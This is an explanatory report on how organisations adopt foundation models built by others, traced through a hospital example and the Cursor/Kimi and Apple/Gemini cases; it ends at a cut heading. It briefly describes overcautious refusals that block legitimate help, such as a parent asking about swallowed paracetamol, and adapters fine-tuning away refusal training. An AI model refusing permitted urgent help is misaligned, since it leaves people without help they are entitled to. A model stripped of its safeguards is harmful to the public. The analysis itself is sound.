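# Releasing, adapting and using foundation models built by others: what cannot be changed and where safeguards can go

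## Who builds a foundation model and who takes it over

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and so do many narrower products that summarise contracts, write code or answer customers' questions. Only a few companies train the leading foundation models. Nearly everyone else takes one over, by paying to use it or downloading it, and builds on it.

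An organisation in that position, an adopting organisation, had no say in the model's training data, its architecture or what it was trained to refuse, but its customers will still come to it when something goes wrong. So it needs to know which of the model's properties it can change, which it can only work around, and which only the original developer, the organisation that designed and trained the model, can change.

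Suppose, as a running example, that a hospital group wants an assistant to answer patients' written messages, such as questions about how to prepare for a scan, whether a rash is a known side effect, or what a test result means. About 10,000 messages arrive every day, so if one answer in a thousand is bad, about ten bad answers go out daily. The group has clinicians and an IT department but no machine-learning research team. It has narrowed its options to paying a developer for access to a model over the internet or downloading a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds) and running them on machines it owns or rents.

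### How a developer makes one

The developer starts by collecting enormous quantities of text (and often images, audio and code), much of it from the web, and then discards a good deal of it. In its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, advises developers to remove hate speech, explicit material and personal information, and to check their data against databases of known child sexual abuse material. It also acknowledges that such filtering is hard to reconcile with keeping the data diverse and representative. For example, a crude filter for explicit material may also remove pages about sexual health. The hospital's assistant would then be weaker on that subject, and nobody at the hospital could see why.

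Before training begins, the developer chooses the architecture and the tokenizer. The architecture sets how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and how much text it can take in at once. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words are usually single tokens, while a rare drug name, or an ordinary word in a language that was scarce in the developer's sample, is split into several. A patient who writes in such a language therefore uses more tokens for the same message, which costs more if the developer charges by the token. Adopters nearly always keep the original tokenizer, because replacing the vocabulary means retraining at least the part of the network that represents each token.

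Pre-training comes next, and it is usually the largest stage. The network predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. Repeating this over trillions of tokens puts most of the model's knowledge into the weights. That knowledge ends at the date the developer closed the dataset, so if a regulator withdraws a drug a month later, the weights contain no information about the withdrawal.

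At this point the model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. The developer fixes this in post-training, by training the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers. This teaches it to follow instructions, keep a certain tone and refuse some requests. Somebody has to decide which requests it refuses, and Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, warn that such choices can have wide and sometimes unforeseen effects on the applications that others build. For example, a developer worried about self-harm might train its model to refuse questions about dangerous doses. If a hospital built an assistant on that model, a parent whose toddler had just swallowed paracetamol would get a refusal, when the hospital would want the assistant to tell them immediately to call for help.

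The developer then tests the model. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) calls the developer's quality controls "use-agnostic" because they cover things like general accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without a particular use in mind. The developer chooses what to measure and how bad a score must be to delay the release. It will not have tested the model on this hospital's patients, for example, and any fault outside its tests ships with the model.

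In the last step, release, the developer decides who may have the model, in what form, at what price and under what licence. This may be the most important decision for an adopter, because it determines how many of the developer's earlier decisions the adopter cannot change.

### Why adopters do not repeat the work

Cost is the main reason most organisations take over a foundation model instead of building one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours of computing on H100 chips (a standard Nvidia data-centre processor), 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. A hospital group that rented a hundred H100s would need about 280 years to do the same computing. OpenAI, whose data centres hold the equivalent of some 1.7 million H100s according to Epoch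 AI, could in principle do it in six days. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year. If that trend held, a leading model trained one year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion.

These figures cover only the training of one finished model, which is the smaller part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, and other research. Spending has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. The 2026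 figure includes the cost of serving customers, so it overstates the cost of building models. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the company's infrastructure contracts at $630 billion in total, 70 per cent of which it cannot cancel.

Staff are the other large expense. A 2024 study by Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a leading model to research staff. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That figure includes the sales and legal departments, and the team behind any single model is smaller. The hospital group has no staff who develop foundation models.

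If nine-tenths of the money goes on finding out what works, a latecomer who already knows what works should be able to build a comparable model for much less. Denain and Wu raise this possibility and look at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over twelve months. MiniMax put a larger share of its spending into final runs than OpenAI did, as would be expected if latecomers need less research, but Z.ai hardly differed from OpenAI. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide. The answer makes little difference to a hospital, because even the cheaper route costs more than $100 million a year.

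The hospital also could not copy how the leading developers build their models, because they publish less and less about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that industry now produces over 90 per cent of notable models, and that developers of the most capable ones increasingly withhold their training code, the size of their datasets and the number of weights.

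Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, belongs to a different order of expense. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite a 2023 finding that it typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training. For Grok 4 that ceiling would be $4.9 million, which still sounds like a lot. In practice the gap can be far wider, as a formula that Denain and Wu use for converting computation into money makes clear:

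cost = total calculations ÷ calculations one chip performs in an hour × price of one chip-hour

These estimates are for a chip that can perform 989 trillion calculations a second at its peak, runs at 15 to 35 per cent of that peak in pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning, and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Training a recent leading model takes about 10^26 calculations, according to Epoch AI, which would cost $120 million to $560 million. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model with 10 billion weights on 50,000 past exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations per weight per token, so this would take 9 × 10^18 calculations, or between $11 and $51 of chip time. A model ten times the size would cost ten times as much, which is still a very small expense for a hospital. The hospital would notice the time its clinicians spend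 selecting, checking and correcting 50,000 examples far more than the chip rental.

### Four access routes

The first of the hospital's two offers is a paid interface, or API. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and the hospital's software sends each message there and gets an answer back. The price includes the computing power. The developer also stays involved. Küspert and colleagues note that it sets the conditions of access, can log customers' use and respond to misuse, and keeps changing the model based on what it learns from that use.

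Some developers also offer hosted fine-tuning. The adopter uploads examples, the developer trains a customised version on them, and the adopter uses that version through the same interface without holding the weights. If the hospital does this, its training examples, which are patients' messages, end up on someone else's server.

When the weights are downloadable, as in the hospital's second offer, the exchange can be over in an afternoon. The adopter downloads the files and documentation, and can then inspect, change and run the weights without asking anyone. It must find its own computing power, which Küspert and colleagues describe as a possible barrier even to loading a model. People often call such models "open", which overstates the adopter's freedom. Srikumar and colleagues point out that the licences of leading open models typically carry restrictions, for instance on the size of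 the user base or on where users live.

A few developers publish the training data and code along with the weights. The usual examples are OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. An adopter can then look up what the model learned from, even if it still can't afford to train the model again. The hospital, for example, might check whether the data contained any decent medical text.

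The routes overlap in practice. Cloud companies run downloadable models on their own machines and sell access through an interface, so the hospital could use an open model without owning the hardware to run it. A route sometimes lets adopters change fewer of the developer's decisions than they expect.

### Four roles, often in one company

The usual way of dividing up the parties comes from a map of actors that Srikumar and colleagues published in July 2024, after Partnership on AI and GitHub held a workshop that April. The map runs from suppliers of chips and data to app stores, social networks and users, with evaluators working at several points. Four of its roles matter most for an organisation adopting a model.

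On the map, the original developer is the "model provider"; Meta, which developed the Llama models, is one example. A host makes other people's models available for download or runs them for customers. Hugging Face, the best-known model library, does both. An adapter changes the model itself, usually by further training. The map's example is Meditron, a version of Llama that its makers fine-tuned for medicine, which is close to the hospital's case. A deployer puts a model to use in a product or service. The hospital will be a deployer whichever offer it takes.

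The map records what a group of experts agreed on in a workshop, and others divide the roles differently. When Williams and colleagues revised it in March 2025, they defined a "downstream developer" as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another's model, and counted software built around the model as a modification. By that definition, a hospital would be modifying a model if it wrote an elaborate program to steer it through a paid interface. This report uses "adapter" only for those who change the weights, because changing them carries different technical risks.

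One company often holds several of these roles. OpenAI trains the GPT models and also runs a store for applications that others build on them. Meta trains Llama and offers its own chatbot. If the hospital uses the paid interface without changing it, it is only a deployer. If it downloads weights and fine-tunes them, it is also an adapter, and if it then runs the resulting model for neighbouring hospitals, it is a host as well.

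There are also many parties, and most of them know little about one another. Williams and colleagues cite a count of over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. They argue that adopters may have too little information about the underlying model to find the risks they have introduced, while the original developer cannot foresee everything others will do with its model. Srikumar and colleagues conclude that, as a result, there can be risks that no one takes responsibility for.

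### Two places for a safeguard

A model-level safeguard is a protection trained into the weights. In post-training, the developer shows the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, until declining becomes its usual response. The protection comes with the weights, so the adopter doesn't need to install or maintain anything. But because it is a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule, later training can weaken it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and an adapter that overrides this training.

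A system-level safeguard sits outside the model's weights. It may be a filter on incoming or outgoing messages, a limit on what the model has permission to do, or a person who reviews its answers. The hospital could send every message that mentions chest pain straight to a nurse, and it could deny the assistant access to prescriptions. It does not have to build every safeguard itself. Partnership on AI points to Llama Guard, a separate model that Meta publishes for screening a chatbot's inputs and outputs. These safeguards do not depend on how the main model was trained, but they protect patients only while somebody keeps them running. A developer that offers a paid interface can run filters on its own servers, but those filters do not come with downloaded weights, so a hospital that chooses the weights has to supply its own.

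## Listing what can still be changed

Before it accepts either offer, the hospital group should list the developer's decisions and mark which of them it could still change. It doesn't need a research team for this, only someone from IT, a clinician who knows what patients write, and whoever reads the contracts. They could work like this:

1. Write down the exact model and version, the access route, and every company between the developer and the hospital. If the seller built its model on someone else's, that earlier model goes on the list too.
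2. List the decisions that shape the assistant's answers. The ten in the table below are a reasonable start.
3. For each decision, name what somebody would have to alter (a setting, a file, the weights) and who holds it.
4. Mark the decision *changeable* if the hospital's own staff can alter it, and put it back, as part of their ordinary work. Mark it *at a cost* if that takes further training, a contractor or new machinery, or could damage something else the model does. Mark it *fixed* if only the developer can alter it, or if the hospital could never afford to.
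5. Try out the marks that matter most. A developer's manual may promise that customers can adjust refusals through instructions, but the hospital only knows this once it has written the instruction and sent in fifty real questions about doses.
6. Beside every fixed entry that could hurt a patient, write a way around it or a reason to turn the offer down.

The marks hold for one version on one date, so somebody has to go through them again whenever the supplier changes the model.

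The finished table would look roughly like this for a hospital group with an IT department, some money for contractors and no researchers. "Instructions" are the standing text that the hospital's software sends with every message, and "tools" are programs the model can call, such as an appointment lookup. Contract terms differ between developers, so the hospital would have to check the first two columns against its own contract.

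| Decision | Paid interface | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloadable weights | Weights with data and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, but the hospital can search it |
| Tokenizer | Fixed | Fixed | At a cost: a contractor could add tokens for drug names | At a cost |
| Architecture | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Built-in knowledge | Fixed | At a cost | At a cost | At a cost |
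| Refusal behaviour | Fixed, apart from what instructions can shift | At a cost, within the developer's rules | At a cost | At a cost |
| Instructions | Changeable | Changeable | Changeable | Changeable |
| Filters | Hospital's own changeable, developer's fixed | Hospital's own changeable, developer's fixed | Changeable, but the hospital must supply them all | Changeable, but the hospital must supply them all |
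| Tools | Changeable | Changeable | Changeable | Changeable |
| Logging | Hospital's own records changeable, developer's fixed | Hospital's own records changeable, developer's fixed | Changeable | Changeable |
| Version | Fixed: the developer sets the retirement date | Fixed: the customised model retires with its base | Changeable | Changeable |

The top three rows are nearly the same in every column, even when a developer publishes its data, as Nvidia did with two of its Nemotron models in March 2026, according to VentureBeat.

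Built-in knowledge is easier to work around. When a patient asks how to prepare for a scan, the hospital's software can look up the current preparation sheet and send it to the model with the question. This works on every route. The old advice stays in the weights, though, and the model may give it when the lookup finds nothing.

Refusals are harder to change. If no instruction gets a rented model to help the parent whose toddler has swallowed paracetamol, the hospital has to detect such messages and send them to a nurse before they reach the model. If the hospital had the weights, it could train the model not to refuse, but this might weaken other refusals it wanted to keep.

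Even large customers run into the limits in the entries for a rented model's filters and version. The Cursor Research Team (2026), whose company makes a popular AI programming tool, reports in *Composer 2 Technical Report* that when Cursor tested OpenAI's models on a public benchmark, OpenAI's safety filters refused five of the tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex. Cursor scored these as zero. OpenAI later set a cutoff date of 12 November 2026 for Cursor's access to its models. It has since extended the access without announcing a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

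### Supply chains as graphs

The difference between what can be changed and what is fixed can also be described mathematically. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) draw a supply chain as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point v is a component (in their paper, a model or a dataset), and an arrow runs from u to v if somebody used u to make v. The parents of v are the components with arrows into v, and its ancestors are all the components from which a path of arrows leads to v. They write h_v for the operation that produces v from its parents, such as a fine-tuning run.

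If the hospital fine-tunes downloaded weights, an arrow runs from the developer's dataset to the base model. Arrows also run to the finished assistant from the base model and from the hospital's 50,000 past exchanges. The assistant therefore has two parents and, counting the developer's dataset, three ancestors.

Hopkins and colleagues point out that AI components, unlike Lego bricks, don't keep their properties when someone combines them. They call a component v non-modular if two different sets of operations, (h_v, h_a, h_b, …) and (h′_v, h′_a, h′_b, …), where a and b are ancestors of v, would give v the same behaviour. Nobody can then tell from the behaviour which set of operations caused it.

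If the assistant tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner before a scan, the advice could come from an old web page, a rater the developer paid, or a nurse's reply among the hospital's own examples. The hospital can fine-tune again without the nurse's replies, for at most about $50 of chip time, and see whether the advice goes away. If it doesn't, the cause is in the developer's training data, and the hospital can't trace it unless the developer has published that data.

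Hopkins and colleagues use the term "dispersed control" for the problem in the fixed cells. Suppose a different organisation owns each component, and let H_v be the set of operations that the owner of component v can carry out. Control over v is m-dispersed if the owners of components up to m steps upstream could change their own operations so that nothing in H_v restores v's earlier behaviour. For example, suppose a developer updates the model behind its paid interface, and the hospital's assistant starts refusing questions about doses. If neither rewording the instructions nor changing the surrounding software restores the answers, control over the assistant is 1-dispersed.

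The access route largely determines H_v. A customer of a paid interface can change instructions, filters and its own software, while an organisation with the weights can also train the model. Another advantage of downloading the weights is that the copy on the hospital's machines doesn't change when the developer updates its model.

The definition is too strict, however, for filling in a table. It requires an exact match with the old behaviour, which almost any update to a rented model would rule out, and it does not include price. The hospital would do better to set a tolerance, for example that its clinicians judge the new answers to a set of test messages to be as safe as the old ones, and then work out how much it would have to spend to stay within that tolerance.

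### Explanations passed along a chain

In one of the two cases Hopkins and colleagues work through, an employer screens job applicants with AI and has to explain each decision. The employer's model relies on the output of another company's model, which may rely on a third company's, and each company can examine only its own model. So each company passes an explanation downstream, and the employer combines them.

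These are local linear explanations, the kind that the widely used tools LIME and SHAP produce. For a given applicant, such an explanation is the linear formula that best predicts how small random changes to the applicant's details would affect the model's output. For instance, it might show that an extra year of experience raises the score by two points. By the chain rule, multiplying the explanations of successive models gives an explanation for the whole line. But each company has to estimate its explanation by querying its model many times, so every factor in the product contains an error.

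For a single line of d models, Hopkins and colleagues prove that

error₁ ≤ C₃^(d−1) × error_d + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + C₃² + … + C₃^(d−2))

Here error_d is the expected squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and error₁ is the error in what the employer tells the applicant. The constant C₃ rises with how strongly each model reacts to its inputs and with the variance of the estimation errors. The constant C₄ also depends on that variance. If C₃ is 2, a line of five models can multiply the upstream error by 16, and the second term adds to that. If C₃ is ½, the same line shrinks the upstream error to a sixteenth or less, so the bound grows exponentially with depth only when C₃ is greater than 1. Hopkins and colleagues also construct a line that reaches the bound, so nobody can tighten it without adding assumptions.

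The analysis assumes that each model responds smoothly to small changes and that the nudges are vanishingly small. It also assumes that the estimation errors average zero, have the same variance, and are independent of everything upstream. The errors would not be independent if all the companies used the same faulty explanation software.

Hopkins and colleagues also assume that the employer won't probe the whole line itself, because a single explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries. That seems too pessimistic for occasional disputes. At a cent a query, a thousand queries cost $10. Explaining all 10,000 of the hospital's messages each day would cost $100,000, but the hospital could easily pay $10 to investigate a complaint.

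Hopkins and colleagues ran simulations to see what happens when each model has several parents. The models were tiny three-layer networks that took in 12 artificial numerical features and returned a score. In each of 50 trials, the researchers compared the combined explanation with one computed on the whole system at once, using 100 inputs.

The two explanations differed more in direction as the chain got deeper or wider. The median and 90th-percentile errors grew, but the 10th-percentile error did not. An applicant who followed the combined explanation also had to change more about themselves to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

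These results should carry over to chains of models that pass one another numbers, such as the risk scores some hospitals calculate. They carry over poorly to large language models, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts and the smoothness assumption therefore has no obvious counterpart in text. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their result is a reason to be careful with any information passed down a chain. That is sensible advice, but the theorem doesn't cover test reports or model documentation, so it gives no reason to think that errors in those grow exponentially.

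### A constraint set upstream

The other case concerns a constraint that the original developer builds in. Suppose the developer trains a base model f_p so that, given some other facts Z, its output hardly depends on a sensitive attribute X₁, such as sex. Let ε_p be the largest dependence that remains. An adapter fine-tunes this into a model f_v and has an aim of its own, which is to keep the dependence on a different attribute X₂ below η_v. Hopkins and colleagues represent both models as sums of the same features φᵢ:

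f_p(x) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(x) and f_v(x) = Σ rᵢφᵢ(x)

The developer chose the features and the coefficients wᵢ. The adapter can choose only the new coefficients rᵢ. If ε_v is the adapted model's dependence on X₁, then

C₅ × ε_v/ε_p ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ C₆ × η_v

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the adapter's coefficients. The adapter can undo the developer's constraint by letting ε_v grow, but this raises the minimum size of the coefficients. The adapter's own aim, a small η_v, lowers the maximum. When the two limits meet, the adapter has to give up part of its aim or leave some of the developer's constraint in place, and the narrower choice of coefficients may also make the model less accurate.

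However, C₅ and C₆ depend on the features and on the direction of the adapter's coefficients, so they are not really constants. For some directions, the upper limit disappears. An adapter therefore can't tell from the inequality alone whether it will run into the conflict.

To see how this works in practice, Hopkins and colleagues trained over 10,000 image classifiers on Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. Each classifier has to identify the type of bird. The background stands in for the sensitive attribute, because a model can easily learn to label anything near water a water bird.

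They trained base models with unfairness penalties ranging from zero to very strong, then fine-tuned each one with its own penalty. Their three definitions of fairness required the two backgrounds to have equal rates of positive classification, equal false-positive rates, or both equal false-positive rates and equal true-positive rates.

The stronger the penalty on the base model, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the fine-tuned models. The definition of fairness used for the base model also mattered more than the one used in fine-tuning. Results were not consistently better when the two definitions matched. Hopkins and colleagues add that this is not an argument against fairness constraints, since a developer that imposes none is also making a choice that has downstream effects.

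Hopkins and colleagues ran their experiment on ResNet18, which is far smaller than a large language model, with about 12 million weights. They fine-tuned only the last layer, which fits their theory's assumption that the features stay as the developer left them. But people who adapt language models usually change the network's behaviour at many layers, so they may have ways to avoid the conflict that the experiment ruled out.

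The result would apply most directly if the hospital left the language model unchanged and trained a small classifier to flag urgent messages from the model's internal representations. It is also a good reason to test several things at once when doing ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trained its model to treat writers of all ages alike, and the hospital then trains it to take chest pain more seriously in a 70-year-old. If the hospital tests only messages about chest pain, it will miss any damage to the answers about rashes.

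### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Some entries on the hospital's list are fixed only because the hospital is small. Cursor had the money and staff to change much more. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a programming model it developed from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, in this case 32 billion of 1.04 trillion.

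Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earns a high score. This changed all the weights. The tasks ran in close copies of Cursor's own product, with the same tools. Cursor could shape quite small habits this way. For example, it watched for odd behaviour, such as long trains of thought in code comments, and added rewards to correct it where needed.

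It even made a small addition to the architecture, training extra layers that predict several tokens ahead to make the model faster. It also worked around the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. According to VentureBeat, when Composer 2 nears that limit, it condenses its work so far to about 1,000 tokens and continues, and the training rewarded summaries that helped it finish the task.

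On CursorBench, a test Cursor made from its engineers' sessions, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming test, Cursor measured a rise from 65.1 to 73.7, but Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi, which would leave almost no improvement. On Terminal-Bench, another public test, Composer 2 scored 61.7, while Cursor measured Kimi at 47.3 and Moonshot reported 50.8. The training clearly helped, but by far the largest gain was on the test Cursor designed around its own product.

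Cursor still took the core of the network as Moonshot had designed it, which caused a problem during reinforcement learning. Tiny numerical differences could lead two sets of machines to use different parts of the network for the same token, so Cursor had to record the choices made on one set and replay them on the other. Cursor also couldn't remove any of the data Moonshot had trained Kimi on, though it could add its own.

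eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice-president, Lee Robinson, as saying that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own share at 85 per cent. If Cursor calculated both figures in the same way, it spent about three times as much computation as had gone into Kimi on Composer 2, and nearly six times as much on Composer 2.5. Yet both versions started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, with the same training data behind them. The share may matter in law, but it is a poor measure of control.

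Cursor's launch post of 19 March did not mention Kimi. Customers learned about it because a developer called Fynn, VentureBeat reports, intercepted the traffic from Cursor's software and within hours found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor then confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and explained that Cursor used Kimi through the host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. VentureBeat still questioned whether Cursor had initially met the licence's attribution requirements. Cursor does name Kimi as the base of Composer 2.5.

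Hopkins and colleagues observe that an organisation usually knows its parents in the graph but not everything further upstream. For example, if Cursor's customers had made an inventory at the launch, they would have listed Cursor as the original developer and got the top rows wrong. The hospital could make the same mistake if it bought its assistant from a medical software company, so it should ask the company for the name of the base model in writing.

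To change what Moonshot had already decided, Cursor had to become a developer. It trained its next model, Grok 4.5, jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor's own users and tools. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, which Cursor (2026) expected to give it access to the world's largest fleet of AI processors. Even as a developer, Cursor did not fully control the training data. Its *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that an old copy of the company's own code was accidentally included in the training set, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

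### Apple and Google

Apple had more to start with, including its own chips and two earlier generations of models. In January 2026 it announced jointly with Google (2026) that its next generation of models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple later described a smaller role for Google, saying that the two companies had collaborated on five custom-built models and that Apple had designed the architectures. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* quotes Apple's AI vice-president, Amar Subramanya, as saying that Apple trained four of them on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Gemini. Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, said that Apple uses none of the models Google offers to customers.

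Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, leaves the adopter free to choose the architecture. This mattered to Apple because some of its models have to run on the customer's device. One of them, AFM 3 Core Advanced, keeps 20 billion weights in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. Apple could hardly have got this design by downloading someone else's model. It also chose its own mixture of training data, did its own post-training and added filter models for particular languages. It could discard any Gemini answers it disliked before training on the rest.

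The answers Apple kept reflect Google's decisions about facts, tone and refusals. After training on them, Apple could not separate out their influence, just as the hospital could not trace the advice about blood thinners. However, a later update to Gemini would not change the models Apple had already trained.

How much Apple took from Google is less clear than how much Cursor took from Moonshot. "Based on" Gemini could mean that Apple started from Gemini's weights, but Subramanya's description suggests that Apple used only Gemini's outputs. Apple writes that all its models shared a common initial foundation, but does not say whether Google supplied it. Subramanya's description did not cover the fifth and most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, whose quality he called similar to that of Google's leading Gemini models.

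Apple also depends on Google for hardware. It did its pre-training on Google's TPU chips, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia processors in Google's data centres. If Google ended that arrangement, Apple could fall back on AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on Apple's own chips. In Apple's tests, Cloud Pro scored roughly 10 per cent higher than AFM 3 Cloud for overall satisfaction with text answers and 14 per cent higher on mathematics, so the loss would be noticeable but not severe. The loss might be greater for the complex, many-step tasks that Apple built Cloud Pro to handle.

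## Choosing the base model

The hospital group can't change a model's training data or architecture, but it can choose which model to use. If many of its patients write in Polish, picking a model trained on plenty of Polish text will help them more than spending months rewriting the instructions for a model trained on hardly any.

Choosing the base model is often the strongest influence an adopter has on design, but it is a crude one because the adopter has to take a whole model. If one model works well in Polish and another answers questions about drug doses, a hospital can't combine the two.

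The order of the checks greatly affects how much work they take. The hospital should first rule out models that fail its absolute requirements, most of which it can check against the contracts in an afternoon. Reading the published evidence on the remaining models takes a few days. Testing on real messages takes clinicians' time, so it should come last and cover at most two or three models.

### Requirements that rule models out

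The hospital should first establish where its data may go. If its lawyers conclude that patients' messages must stay in the country, it cannot use any paid interface with servers abroad, however good the model. The same model may still be acceptable if the hospital can download it and run it on machines in the country.

The hospital should then check the licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. About 61 per cent had a standard permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allows almost any use. Another 18 per cent had a custom licence with an acceptable use policy, a list of uses the developer restricts or forbids. The hospital would have to check that list for any terms on medical advice. If it plans to share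 its version with its neighbours, it also needs to know which licence terms it must pass on. Seventy-five models had no explicit licence, and the hospital should avoid them.

Hardware rules out many of the strongest downloadable models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At one byte per weight, its weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Renting those chips around the clock would cost between $460,000 and $920,000 a year at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. A model with 10 billion weights fits on one chip, which would cost $13,000 to $26,000 a year. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) notes that some open models are small enough to run on a personal device.

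For a paid interface, the hospital also needs to know how long the developer promises to keep the version available. If approving a clinical tool takes nine months and the developer promises only twelve months of availability, the hospital can use the tool for three months before it has to start the approval process again.

### What developers publish and what they leave out

The hospital can read the developer's documentation for each model that remains. Downloadable models usually come with a model card, a document that describes what the model is for, how it scored on tests and what its limits are. Developers of paid models publish similar documents. Most developers report many test scores but very little about how they made the model.

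The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures these gaps by counting how many of 100 pieces of information a developer publishes about its flagship model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and found a mean of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were in the middle group. So were three developers of well-known open models: DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), and Meta, which fell from 60 to 31 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*).

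The fall in the mean probably overstates the decline, because the researchers changed the list and made several items harder to satisfy. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, and how people use the finished model. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. This matters to a hospital because a model trained on the questions in a medical exam may score well on it and still do badly with patients. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

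Publishing the weights doesn't guarantee good documentation either. Wan and colleagues found that, among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

The total score is a poor guide for choosing a model, because a company gets as much credit for disclosing the water it used in training as for explaining how it retires old versions. The hospital would do better to look up perhaps ten items that affect its patients, such as the mix of languages in the training data, the models this one derives from, the change log, and how long the developer keeps customers' data. It should also check which model the researchers scored, because a newer model from the same company may have better or worse documentation. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports scores for models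 including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Llama 4.

Chae and colleagues argue that model cards would not be enough even if developers took more care over them. Of the 500 models they examined, 498 had a card and 376 had fields about safety, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. When they searched the cards for words connected with particular risks, they found words about information security in 288 and about harmful bias in 183. Coverage depended mostly on which company wrote the card. The number of downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation, so the hospital can't assume that a popular model has good documentation.

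Counting words is a weak way to judge documents, since a developer can mention bias without having tested for it. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" but leave out what the developer tested and how the model failed. Their other complaint, which is more serious for a hospital, is that many developers train partly on the outputs of other companies' models, as Apple did with Gemini, but rarely disclose this in any standard way. An adopter then can't tell which company's refusal behavior the model has picked up. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page lists how Moonshot collected the training data as "Undisclosed".

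The paper proposes three layers:

- **Information.** A safety card would name the models and synthetic data that went into this one, who shaped its refusals, and how it behaved under realistic misuse.
- **Norms.** Developers would adopt a standard template for acceptable use policies.
- **Law.** A licence written for AI models would make the policy binding. Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that a policy published beside it may have no legal force.

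The safety card would help the hospital most, because it would provide information that the hospital has no means of finding itself. The licence mainly protects against misuse by others, and its legal basis is uncertain, since Chae and colleagues themselves doubt that copyright covers weights. They also concede that developers would still be reporting on themselves, and suggest outside audits as a remedy. They leave it to future research to test whether the three layers would reduce harm.

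### Government evaluations

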